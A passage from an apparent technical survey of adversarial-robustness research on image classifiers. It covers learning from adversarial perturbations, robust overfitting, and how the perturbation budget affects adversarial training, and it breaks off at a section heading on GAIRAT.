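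In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues separated information about the classes from information that makes a model robust. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented it internally in nearly the same way as the training image. They then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way. It was 85.4% accurate on unperturbed test images and 21.9% accurate under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network as the source, the new network was 87.7% accurate on unperturbed images but 0% accurate under attack. Training data can thus contain plenty of information about the classes and still produce a model with no robustness, so a perturbation that is informative in perturbation learning isn't necessarily useful for robust training.

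### A perturbation as a sum of training images

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out where the class information could come from in a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer and separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It trains for an unlimited time on images that are nearly perpendicular to one another, which is common among random vectors with many entries. An earlier theorem shows that such a network gives the same answers as a linear classifier:

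f(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

Here z is the input to classify, xₙ and yₙ are the training images and their labels, and each λₙ is a positive weight. The inner product ⟨xₙ, z⟩ multiplies the two images value by value and adds up the results, so it is large when they are alike. In effect, the classifier takes a weighted sum of the training labels, giving more weight to those whose images are more similar to z.

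The normal of this boundary is the vector q = Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ, which adds up the images of the positive class and subtracts those of the negative class. The strongest ℓ2 perturbation towards a target label y′ follows the normal:

δ = ε y′ q / ‖q‖

For example, suppose the training set has two images with equal weights, (2, 0) in the positive class and (0, 2) in the negative class. Then q/‖q‖ is about (0.71, −0.71). A perturbation towards the positive class adds some of the positive image and subtracts some of the negative one. It is (0.07, −0.07) when ε = 0.1 and (0.71, −0.71) when ε = 1. Both perturbations combine the training images in the same proportions, but the second is ten times as long.

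A perturbation can look like noise and still contain class information because it is a faint blend of all the training images. These images are nearly perpendicular, so they don't cancel one another out.

### How the budget competes with the wrong labels

The new network trains on images xₙ + δₙ with target labels yₙ′. If these perturbed images are also nearly perpendicular, the same theorem applies to the new network, with new weights λₙ′. Each training example then contributes two things to its decision about z. The image contributes yₙ′⟨xₙ, z⟩, which is misleading when yₙ′ is the wrong label. The perturbation contributes yₙ′ × ε yₙ′⟨q, z⟩/‖q‖, in which the target label appears twice. Since yₙ′ is +1 or −1, its square is always 1, so the wrong label cancels and every perturbation votes the same way. After dividing by the sum of the weights, Kumano and colleagues get:

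new f(z) = M(z) + ε f(z) / ‖q‖

The term M(z) is a weighted average of the contributions from the mislabelled images. The other term is the original classifier's score, scaled by the budget.

Suppose a test image belongs to the positive class, its mislabelled term M(z) is −0.3, and f(z)/‖q‖ is 0.5. The new network's score is then −0.3 + 0.5ε. With ε = 0.2 the score is −0.2, so the network misclassifies the image. The score is zero at ε = 0.6, and with ε = 1 it is 0.2, so the network classifies the image correctly. A larger ε only helps the perturbations outweigh the wrong labels, because their directions in the training set stay the same.

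The mislabelled term can also shrink even if the budget stays the same. If the targets are random, contributions from different images partly cancel, so the term gets weaker as the training set grows. In the same example, if more images reduced M(z) to −0.1, any budget above 0.2 would be enough. Kumano and colleagues show that, for test images that slightly resemble many training images, the advantage of the perturbation term over the mislabelled term grows with the square root of the number of training images. The advantage disappears for a test image that closely resembles a few training images and hardly resembles the rest, and the wrong labels of those few images can then determine the classifier's output.

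With fixed targets, this cancellation doesn't happen, and in general the two terms grow at the same rate. This is consistent with the lower accuracy with fixed targets in the experiments on real images. To explain why the new network succeeds even when every label is flipped, Kumano and colleagues also assume that the original network uses only non-robust features.

If ε could grow without limit, the perturbation term would dominate for every input. Kumano and colleagues note that this matches the intuition that large perturbations restore the standard decision boundary. However, their theorem stops applying long before that. All the perturbations lie along a single line, so large ones make the training images too similar to remain nearly perpendicular, as the theorem requires. The theorem holds only when ε is at most of order √(d/N), where d is the number of values in an image and N is the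 number of training images. In practice, ε is of order √d, which, ignoring constants, is larger by a factor of √N, or about 224 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

### Experiments that vary the budget

Kumano and colleagues tested the predicted effect of ε on artificial data. They trained a one-hidden-layer network on 1,000 images of random noise, each with 10,000 values and a random label. They then generated 10,000 new noise images, perturbed each towards a random target using PGD, and trained a new network on the perturbed images. They tested this network on the original 1,000 images, which were not in its training data. They limited perturbations by ℓ2 size, ℓ∞ size, or the number of values changed (often called the ℓ0 size).

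| Limit on the perturbation | Budgets | Accuracy, uniform noise | Accuracy, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 size | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.78 | 51%, 59%, 67%, 99% | 50%, 55%, 59%, 97% |
| ℓ∞ size | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.03 | 53%, 71%, 86%, 99% | 52%, 60%, 70%, 95% |
| Values changed | 1, 4, 10, 500 | 51%, 58%, 64%, 93% | 50%, 56%, 61%, 76% |

Accuracy started close to the 50% expected from guessing and rose with the budget in all six comparisons. Networks trained on the noise without perturbations stayed at about 50%. Even the largest ℓ2 budget, 0.78, was about 1/74 of the ℓ2 length of the uniform noise images that the perturbations were added to (about 58).

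The budget ε needed for a given accuracy depended heavily on the rest of the setup, so ε alone doesn't predict how much a network will learn from a set of perturbations. With uniform noise and an ℓ2 budget of 0.78, the new network was 99% accurate after training on 10,000 perturbed images, 65% after 100 and 54% after ten. Accuracy also fell from 99% to 80% when the original network had been trained on 10,000 images instead of 1,000.

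These images also have no real classes, because their labels are random. The accuracies therefore measure how well the new network recovers labels that the original network memorised. This result supports the claim that perturbations contain information about the training set, but it isn't evidence that they help a network classify new images.

### Real images and changes to a few pixels

Kumano and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Their ℓ2 budget was 2.0 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Their ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The pixel-limited attack could change up to 10 pixels per image in MNIST, 35 in Fashion-MNIST and 150 in CIFAR-10. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, they picked random targets only from the nine wrong classes, so no image kept its correct label.

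| Perturbation and targets | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, random | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| ℓ2, fixed | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| ℓ∞, random | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| ℓ∞, fixed | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| Few pixels, random | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| Few pixels, fixed | 0.71% | 1.31% | 16.8% |

The CIFAR-10 result for ℓ2 perturbations with random targets, 77.1%, is almost 14 percentage points higher than the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for the same dataset, norm and budget, because the networks and training settings differed. Both groups used only one ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, so these results can't show how accuracy on natural photographs changes with ε.

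The results only partly support Kumano and colleagues' conclusion that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class features for a network to generalise. The 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far above guessing, but 150 pixels is a lot to call "a few". On Fashion-MNIST, the 10.5% with random targets is no better than guessing, and they suggest that a few pixels may not overwrite the features of clothes that fill much of the picture. With fixed targets, the accuracies of 0.71% and 1.31% are far below guessing, which means that the networks relied on the visible digit or garment and gave it the wrong label they had seen in training.

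The attack limited how many pixels could change but not by how much, so few-pixel perturbations may be large in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. Still, they show that class information doesn't have to be spread over the whole image.

When Kumano and colleagues put the perturbations on uniform noise instead of real images, the few-pixel version did about as well as the others. Training on it gave 33.2% accuracy on ordinary test images for MNIST and 26.2% for Fashion-MNIST, compared with 27.9% and 30.2% for ℓ2 perturbations. The Fashion-MNIST result was clearly better than the 10.5% that few-pixel perturbations gave on real images of clothes. The formula with two terms offers a plausible reason, because noise contains no visible garment whose features could outweigh the perturbation. In other cases, switching to noise lowered accuracy. It fell from 92.9% to 27.9% for ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST, and to about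 10% for all three kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suspect that noise is too unlike natural images for a network to learn transferable features from it. Increasing the number of noise images from 60,000 towards 1.2 million raised accuracy in several of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST cases but made little difference in others.

The way an attack constructs its perturbations also matters. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier when added to many different images. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports the same experiment with universal perturbations. The best accuracy was 23.2%, compared with 74.5% for perturbations made separately for each image. This may be because a new network can fit the training labels by memorising the shared patterns, without learning the range of features that real members of a class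 have.

### A limit that a larger budget cannot remove

The theory for perpendicular images excludes most realistic data and budgets. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes both restrictions. Its result covers any data distribution, any budget and a standard attack that takes a single gradient step, but it requires a very wide hidden layer, whose weights barely move during training.

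In this setting, too, a perturbation points along a weighted sum of the training images, with the positive class added and the negative class subtracted. Unlike in the earlier theory, the weights in the sum depend on the image under attack. Training images similar to it count for more, so different images get different perturbations. The direction also now includes an error, mostly from the original network's random initial weights. The sum can grow with the training time and the number of values per image, while the error stays roughly constant, so training the original network for longer can align the perturbation more closely with the sum.

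Kumano and colleagues then ask when the new network will give the same answer as the original one. Suppose first that it trains on the perturbations alone, without any images underneath. The theorem uses a simplified score for each network, f̂(z) for the original and ĝ(z) for the new one, and guarantees the same answer with high probability if three conditions hold:

- f̂(z) is far enough from zero, where "enough" is of the order of 1 + 1/T_f.
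- ĝ(z) is far enough from zero, where "enough" is of the order of 1/T_f + (√d/ε)(1/T_g + 1/√N).
- f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign.

Here T_f and T_g are the training times of the original and new networks. The budget ε appears explicitly in only one term of the threshold for ĝ(z). For example, if T_f = 10, T_g = 100, d = 100 and N = 10,000, and the constants and logarithms that the theorem leaves out are set to 1, the threshold is 0.1 + 0.2/ε. It is 0.3 for ε = 1, 0.2 for ε = 2 and 0.11 for ε = 20. An input with a ĝ score of 0.15 meets the condition once ε is greater than 4, but an input with a score of 0.05 never meets it, because the threshold can't go below 0.1.

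The remaining 0.1 is the 1/T_f term, which reflects the error in the direction of the perturbation. A longer perturbation helps against everything else in the training data, but it scales up this error and the useful part equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. Only better perturbations, from an original network that has trained for longer, can improve that ratio.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The networks may still agree on an input that fails one of them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The floor therefore limits what Kumano and colleagues can prove about larger budgets, but it may not limit accuracy in practice as much.

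If the perturbations are added to mislabelled images, the threshold for ĝ(z) has a larger part that depends on the similarity between z and those images. A larger ε or a larger training set shrinks this part. The perturbation and the wrong label therefore compete under these more general assumptions, as they did in the theory for perpendicular images.

Kumano and colleagues varied the perturbation size ε on artificial data and on two-class versions of MNIST (the digits 1 and 2) and Fashion-MNIST (T-shirts and ankle boots). At ε = 0, the new network's accuracy stayed at about 50%, as expected with nothing to learn from. In their standard tests on one kind of Gaussian data, the average change per value was 0.001 when training on perturbations alone and 0.1 when training on perturbed images. On another kind, it was 0.001 and 0.01. They chose these values themselves, but the values fit the prediction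 that a perturbation has to be larger when it is added to a mislabelled image. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used the same standard budget, an ℓ2 size of 0.14, for both kinds of training.

The theory's main weakness is the network width it requires, which grows at least with the square of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that square is over nine million, before accounting for training time. In the experiments, about 100 hidden units were enough for Gaussian data, so the requirement may be far stricter than necessary. The proofs also cover only two classes and two-layer networks. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the proofs to low-level features made directly from the training images, while deep networks also detect more abstract features that an attack could exploit.

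### Perturbations that carry no usable features

Perturbation learning shows that some adversarial perturbations contain class information, but not that all of them do. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit flaws in the classifier rather than properties of the data. He designed the perturbations not to transfer to other networks and found that he couldn't train a good classifier on the resulting examples.

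This result shows that how well a perturbation fools a network does not determine how much a network can learn from it. In the linear theory, the strongest attack has only one possible direction, which is a combination of training images. A deep network can be attacked in more directions. Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was close to an image, and there is no reason to expect all such directions to contain equally useful features. Perturbations of the same size can therefore probably be either informative or uninformative, depending on their direction.

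Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features, but reply that useful non-robust features are enough to keep models vulnerable unless training discourages models from using them. They also read Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer. Both positions can be right, because Nakkiran showed that uninformative adversarial examples exist, and the original experiment showed that a standard attack finds informative ones.

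Another objection is that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features, the kind that people can see, and that the new network might learn from these. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that robust features could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, out of a total of 88%, in the version with random targets. Ilyas and colleagues describe the accuracy available from this leakage as small.

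The new network's 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets is stronger evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% reached with random targets, because fixed targets guard better against leakage. When targets are random, the visible content of the images is uninformative, so even a faint robust trace of the target class could help a network. Fixed targets make the visible content consistently point to the wrong class, and a faint trace of the right one would have to outweigh it.

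Leakage also makes larger budgets harder to interpret. As ε grows, an attack can alter more of the features that count as robust at smaller budgets, so a rise in accuracy could come from stronger non-robust features or from visible ones. Goh measured the robust share for one dataset. A sweep over budgets would need to repeat that measurement at each ε to tell how much of the gain came from each kind of feature.

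## Does adversarial training with a larger budget give a more robust model?

Training with a moderate budget makes a network far more robust than training with none, but a very large budget can stop it from learning at all. Between these extremes, raising the budget tends to widen the gap between training and test performance. Whether it also makes the model more robust depends on the size of the attack the model must withstand. In this section, perturbation size means the training budget ε, which is the same for every image.

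Adversarial training produces a much more robust model than ordinary training does. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues classified no test images correctly under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, adversarially trained a smaller network with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, or about 0.502. Its best robust accuracy at that budget was 67.7%, measured with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. The two networks have different architectures, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

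### Three ways to score a model

It is harder to say whether one nonzero budget is better than another, because "better" can mean three things:

- higher robust accuracy at a fixed test budget, such as 8/255
- higher robust accuracy at the model's own training budget
- a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images

These measures can rank models differently. Suppose that a model trained at 2/255 withstands attacks of that size on 85% of training images and 78% of test images, but withstands attacks of 8/255 on only 20% of test images. Another model, trained at 8/255, withstands attacks of that size on 75% of training images and 50% of test images. The first model has the higher accuracy at its own budget and the smaller gap between training and test images (7 points against 25), but the second is much more robust to attacks of 8/255 (50% against 20% on test images).

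A small gap alone is not evidence of robustness. A classifier that labels every image a cat has a gap of zero, but it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 test images under any attack.

Accuracy at the training budget is also a poor way to compare models trained with different budgets, because a larger budget makes the test harder. The same model's robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as the test budget grows.

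### Robust overfitting appears at larger budgets

Yu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, and tested each network only at its training budget. Networks trained with large budgets showed pronounced robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training that Rice and colleagues had described, while those trained with small budgets showed none. The same pattern appeared with a larger network, on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 160 on the same scale.

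At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack peaked at 52.3% and fell to 44.4% by the end of training. At an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, it fell from 69.3% to 65.9%.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) had already reported in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that robust overfitting does not occur at small budgets. They give only one budget for each curve, which suggests that they, too, tested each model at the budget it was trained with.

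This design changes the training budget and the test budget together, so either could cause the pattern. Suppose many test images' distance to the decision boundary shrinks from 9/255 to 7/255 late in training. These images would all become new failures in a test at 8/255, but none would in a test at 2/255. So the absence of robust overfitting at small budgets could mean that the networks weren't getting worse, or that the attack was too weak to show it. Testing every model at the same set of budgets throughout training would distinguish these explanations.

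We also can't tell from the sweeps whether a model trained at 10/255 withstands attacks at 8/255 better than one trained at 8/255, or how vulnerable a model trained at 2/255 would be to those attacks.

### Labels that are too confident

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to memorised labels. Standard training uses one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 100% and every other class zero. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes. If the attack moves such an image towards the other class, a well-calibrated classifier should be unsure about the result, but the one-hot label still gives the original class a probability of 100%. Dong and colleagues call such a label "noisy", even if the original image was labelled correctly.

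This explanation predicts that the budget matters, because few perturbed images become ambiguous when ε is small. More do as ε grows, and a network that keeps training eventually memorises their labels.

Dong and colleagues tested whether hard examples are a property of the data rather than of one training run. They trained two networks from different random starting weights and ranked the training images by adversarial loss under each. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement).

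They also showed that networks have ample capacity to memorise training data. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained with TRADES at 8/255, without data augmentation or other regularisation. Robust accuracy reached 99.6% on the training images but was only 0.15% on the test images.

Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it. The network therefore can't easily become confident late in training about an image it was unsure about for most of training. With this penalty, robust accuracy against ten-step PGD at 8/255 was 54.8% at the end of training, instead of 44.9%.

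### Examples that are too easy

Yu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They sorted the perturbed training images by loss and found that training with a small budget produces mostly low losses, while training with a large budget produces a mixture of low and high ones. At a fixed budget of 8/255, removing low-loss images throughout training stopped robust overfitting, but removing high-loss images from around the 100th epoch (pass through the training set) onward did not.

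Yu and colleagues attribute this to the network becoming more robust during training, so that the same attack no longer challenges it on some images. Fitting these images further does harm. They also split the low-loss images into those whose loss was already low before the first learning-rate cut and those whose loss became low afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the robust overfitting.

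They built two remedies on this idea, both of which raise the loss on any image where it falls below a threshold. One scales the loss up. The other perturbs the network's weights in the direction that increases the loss on these images, then trains from there. The following table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at its best during training and at the end:

| Training method | Best | End |
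|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, Yu and colleagues | 48.0% | 42.1% |
| With weight perturbation | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| With loss scaling | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| Plain adversarial training, Dong and colleagues | 47.7% | 41.8% |
| With temporal ensembling | 50.6% | 49.6% |

Loss scaling did far worse under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, where it had seemed excellent, with a best result of 56.9%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the method making networks sensitive to attacks that rescale the logits.

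Weight perturbation and temporal ensembling work about equally well, although one is meant to deal with easy examples and the other with hard ones. The success of either is therefore weak evidence for the explanation behind it. Both methods discourage the network from fitting its training images very confidently late in training, which may be why they work.

"Low loss" also covers a very broad range of images. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.5, which means a probability of 22% for the correct class. For CIFAR-100 it was 4.0, or a probability of 1.8%, when guessing evenly among the 100 classes would give 1%. The remedy therefore applies to almost any image on which the network does noticeably better than guessing, not just the easiest ones.

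### Examples that are too hard

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked images by difficulty, which they measured as each image's average loss under attack over all training epochs. The hardest images tend to be atypical of their class, and some are ambiguous or mislabelled.

They then trained a ResNet-18 at 8/255 on separate sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 from each class, made up of the easiest, the hardest or randomly chosen images. Robust overfitting occurred with the random images but not with the easiest ones. With the hardest images, robust test accuracy stayed close to chance, even after longer training and with other optimisers. Ordinary training did much better on its own hardest images, ranked by their difficulty under ordinary training, so the combination of hard images and a strong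 attack causes the failure.

Liu and colleagues repeated this with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 and ℓ2 budgets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For networks trained on random or hard images, robust test performance deteriorated more at larger budgets. As in the earlier sweeps, the test attack's budget grew with the training budget. The difficulty ranking also depended on the budget, so the set of "hardest 10,000" images changed between budgets.

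When Liu and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images, the loss on the easiest tenth fell first. The loss on the harder groups fell mainly late in training, which is also when robust test error rose. Still, the best robust test accuracy improved as they added progressively harder images to the training set, provided they stopped training early.

The explanations may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues call an image hard if its average loss over training is high, while Yu and colleagues sort images by their current loss. An image that is hard for 100 epochs and then memorised would be hard by the first measure but low-loss by the second. Yu and colleagues found that images whose loss became low late in training caused most of the damage, which fits memorisation well.

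This leaves some questions open, because removing high-loss images at epoch 100 should have removed many of the hard ones, yet robust overfitting continued. An experiment that tracked both loss and difficulty for the same images could show whether the two measures identify the same ones.

### Does the harm from hard examples grow with the budget?

Liu and colleagues prove that it does in a simple linear model, although the training budget turns out not to be the reason. Their data has two classes and several components. In component k, the centres of the two classes are 2rₖ apart, so a small rₖ means hard examples. They train a linear classifier adversarially on examples from a single component l, with an ℓ2 budget, and test it on the whole mixture. With high probability, the robust test error is:

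R(rₗ, ε) = Σ pₖ Φ(rₖ g(rₗ) − ε)

pₖ is the share of component k in the test data, and Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The factor g(rₗ) measures how well the normal of the learned boundary aligns with the true direction between the classes. It rises with rₗ, so training on easier examples gives a better-aligned boundary.

For example, suppose that all test examples have rₖ = 3, and that g is 0.9 after training on easy examples and 0.7 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the errors are 0.3% and 1.8%, respectively. With ε = 1, they are 4.5% and 13.6%, so training on hard examples instead of easy ones adds about 9 points of error, up from about 1.4 without the attack.

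In this formula ε is the size of the test attack. The training budget doesn't appear because it has no effect on the final boundary, as another of their theorems shows. An ℓ2 attack during training moves every point closer to a linear boundary by the same distance, the training budget. If the nearest points to three candidate boundaries are 2, 3 and 5 away, a budget of 1 leaves them 1, 2 and 4 away, and the third boundary is still the best. Sufficiently long training reaches the same boundary for every budget small enough to keep the classes separable.

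Liu and colleagues conclude from the linear result that overfitting becomes more severe as ε grows. Their formula supports this only when ε is the size of the test attack. The formula also shows that the pattern in the experimental sweeps could arise even if the training budget did not affect the model.

For nonlinear networks they prove something about the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. The theorem gives a lower bound on this constant that increases with the quantity:

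γ = σ² + h² − C

The term σ² is the variance of the labels given the input, and it represents the difficulty of the examples. C is the average squared error on the perturbed training examples. An attack can move the output up by at least h and down by at least h on any training example, for any model with an error no higher than C. Since h never decreases as ε increases, a larger training budget raises the bound if the other terms stay fixed. The bound applies only when γ is not negative, which happens late in training once C has become small.

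A large Lipschitz constant allows a small input change to have a big effect, but doesn't guarantee that this happens near real images. The theorem therefore shows only that robust accuracy may fall.

Computing the constant exactly isn't feasible for a deep network, so Liu and colleagues estimated upper bounds for it, in units of 10,000:

| Training images | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 0.75 | ℓ2 1 |
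|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Random 10,000 | 29.0 | 80.0 | 93.6 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 39.3 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 72.4 | 117.6 | 567.2 | 60.6 | 80.1 | 77.6 |

Unlike robust accuracy, these estimates don't depend on a test attack, so they are better evidence that the training budget itself changes the network. For ℓ∞ budgets, the estimate for the hardest images was 12 times the estimate for the easiest at a budget of 2/255, and 39 times at 8/255. For ℓ2 budgets, the ratio was between 18 and 22 at every budget, with no clear trend.

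### A bound on the gap

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, use stability to study the gap between training and test performance. Training is stable if changing a single example in the dataset leaves the final weights nearly the same. The model then can't depend much on any one example, so it should perform similarly on new data.

Their analysis covers convex losses, for which any local minimum is also a global one. In ordinary training with such a loss and small enough steps, a step on an example that both datasets share doesn't push the two runs apart. In adversarial training it can, because slightly different weights may lead the attack to choose a different perturbation. Each step can then add a difference proportional to ε. Adding up the steps gives:

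gap ≤ 2L (L′ε + L/n) × (sum of the step sizes)

L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, L′ limits how fast the loss gradient changes with the input, and n is the total number of training examples. The gap is the expected difference in loss under attack at the training budget. Hosseini and colleagues derived the bound for several machines that train together and share weights with their neighbours. For a single machine, the bound reduces to a known result.

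If L and L′ are 1 and the step sizes add up to 3, the bound is 6(ε + 1/n). More data shrinks the 1/n term but not the ε term, which comes from the perturbation budget. With 100 training examples, the bound is 0.06 for ε = 0 and 0.66 for ε = 0.1. With 10,000, it drops to 0.0006 for ε = 0 but only to about 0.60 for ε = 0.1.

The bound also grows with the length of training, while the error from stopping before the optimum shrinks. After T steps of size μ, the bound is of order μT(ε + 1/n) and the error from stopping early is of order 1/(μT). Ignoring constants, the total error is smallest when μT = 1/√(ε + 1/n). Quadrupling ε + 1/n therefore halves the best training time, which fits the observation that early stopping helps most when the budget is large.

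Hosseini and colleagues tested the prediction with logistic regression on artificial data, using ten machines with ten examples each. The gap grew with both ε and the number of steps. But deep networks don't have convex losses, and an upper bound doesn't prove that the actual gap must grow. The result also concerns only the gap, so it doesn't show whether a larger budget makes the model more or less robust at a fixed test budget.

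### Budgets that are too large to learn from

A larger budget eventually stops being useful. Dong and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training and TRADES both came close to 100% robust accuracy on the training images at 8/255, but neither did at 32/255. At 64/255, plain adversarial training could not converge, even with the correct labels, and TRADES reached only about 50% accuracy on the training images.

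They trace this to unstable gradients. A slight change in the weights changes the gradient of the ordinary loss only slightly. The gradient of the adversarial loss can change by up to 2εK more, where K is a constant, because the attack may switch to a different perturbation. The same mechanism produces the ε term in the stability bound of Hosseini and colleagues. With a large ε, consecutive training steps can point in such different directions that they make little progress.

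Liu and colleagues note that when ε is too large for training to converge, the model becomes a constant classifier. Such a model has high robust error but doesn't overfit, so it would seem good if judged only by the gap between training and test robust error.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, by Min, Chen and Karbasi, describes an obstacle other than optimisation, using a linear case without the difficulties of training a network. In the simplest version, each example is a single number with an average of +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, plus noise. The classifier's score is this number multiplied by a weight w between −W and W. The loss is linear. It equals minus the score for a positive example and the score itself for a negative one.

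An attack with budget ε can reduce the reward by ε|w| on every example. Let u be the average of label times input over the training data, which estimates the true signal, 1. The average reward under attack is wu − ε|w|. The best choice is w = W if u is greater than ε, and w = −W if u is less than −ε. If u is between −ε and ε, the best choice is w = 0, and the classifier does not use its input.

When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, more training data helps with a budget ε of 0.5 but hurts with a budget of 1.5. At 0.5, the average weight over many possible training sets rises from about 0.37W with one training example to 0.99W with 100. At 1.5, it falls from 0.30W to 0.006W, because a single noisy example can push the estimated signal u above ε, but with 100 examples u is nearly always below it.

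Min and colleagues prove that the effect of more training data depends on the adversary's strength. As training data increases, performance on unperturbed test data always improves with a weak adversary, but eventually gets worse with a strong one, whose budget is at least as large as the signal. With an adversary of intermediate strength, performance can improve, deteriorate and then improve again. They also found weak and strong regimes in support vector machines and linear regression.

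These results concern ordinary test loss as the training set grows, not the three outcomes listed at the start of this section. But they show that once the budget ε exceeds the signal, the correct solution to the training problem is to ignore the input. Better optimisation or more data would not help a classifier that had found this solution. Min and colleagues note that budgets used in practice are usually smaller than the signal.

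### Robustness at other budgets

A model that withstands the strongest possible attack at 8/255 also withstands every smaller attack in the same norm. But it may still be less accurate under those smaller attacks than a model trained with a smaller budget. For example, on unperturbed inputs (a test budget of zero), the ordinarily trained network of Ilyas and colleagues was eight percentage points more accurate than the wider network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255.

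Robustness also carries over to somewhat larger attacks. Judging by the boundary distances that Paiton and colleagues measured for their adversarially trained network, over half of the images that withstand an attack at the network's training budget also withstand one twice as large. This carryover seems to have limits, because the 2021 model trained on minimally perturbed examples lost robust accuracy faster than its competitors as the test budget grew.

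In the linear model of Liu and colleagues, training at any ℓ2 budget gives the same final boundary, so all budgets work equally well. But the budget matters in the linear model of Min and colleagues, which uses an ℓ∞ budget and can contain several features. With enough data, training keeps each feature whose signal is larger than the budget ε and ignores the rest.

Suppose there are two features, with signals of 1 and 0.3. A training budget of 0.2 keeps both, while a budget of 0.5 keeps only the stronger one. With W set to 1, the average reward under an attack of size t is 1.3 − 2t for the model with both features and 1 − t for the model with one:

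| Test budget | Trained at 0.2 | Trained at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In this example, the model trained with the smaller budget does better against attacks below 0.3, and the model trained with the larger budget does better above that. This is because the weaker feature helps only until the attack is large enough to reverse it, after which relying on it makes the model do worse. Raising the training budget above 1 would leave a classifier that uses no features.

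## Do training examples near the decision boundary matter most for robustness?

The evidence doesn't show that training examples near the decision boundary matter most for robustness. Some methods that put most of the training weight on these examples did very well against PGD but lost most of their gains under stronger attacks. In *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), shrinking the perturbations of the images closest to the boundary barely changed robustness, but there were probably too few of these images to have much effect either way. The intuition about perturbation size implies that images with a small boundary distance are poor training material.

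### Two opposite treatments

The case for prioritizing examples near the boundary draws on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose boundary depends mainly on the training points nearest to it. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) cites support vector machines as a precedent for its method, GAIRAT.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also argue that networks have limited capacity, so training should concentrate on the images that shape the boundary. Networks that can fit ordinary training images perfectly are still far from fitting the adversarial versions after 100 epochs. As training continues, more images withstand the attack. The researchers argue that these safe images outweigh the few vulnerable ones and cause robust overfitting. In ordinary training, images near the boundary automatically have more influence because their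 losses are higher. They argue that adversarial training weakens this effect because the network learns to prevent large losses, so explicit weights are necessary.

Other researchers start from the same geometry but treat boundary examples in the opposite way. Wang, Ye and colleagues say that MMA, HAT and the temporal ensembling of Dong and colleagues are all based on the view that boundary examples need smaller perturbations or less weight. Dong and colleagues reasoned that a fully confident label is wrong for an image that an attack can easily make ambiguous.

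### GAIRAT counts attack steps

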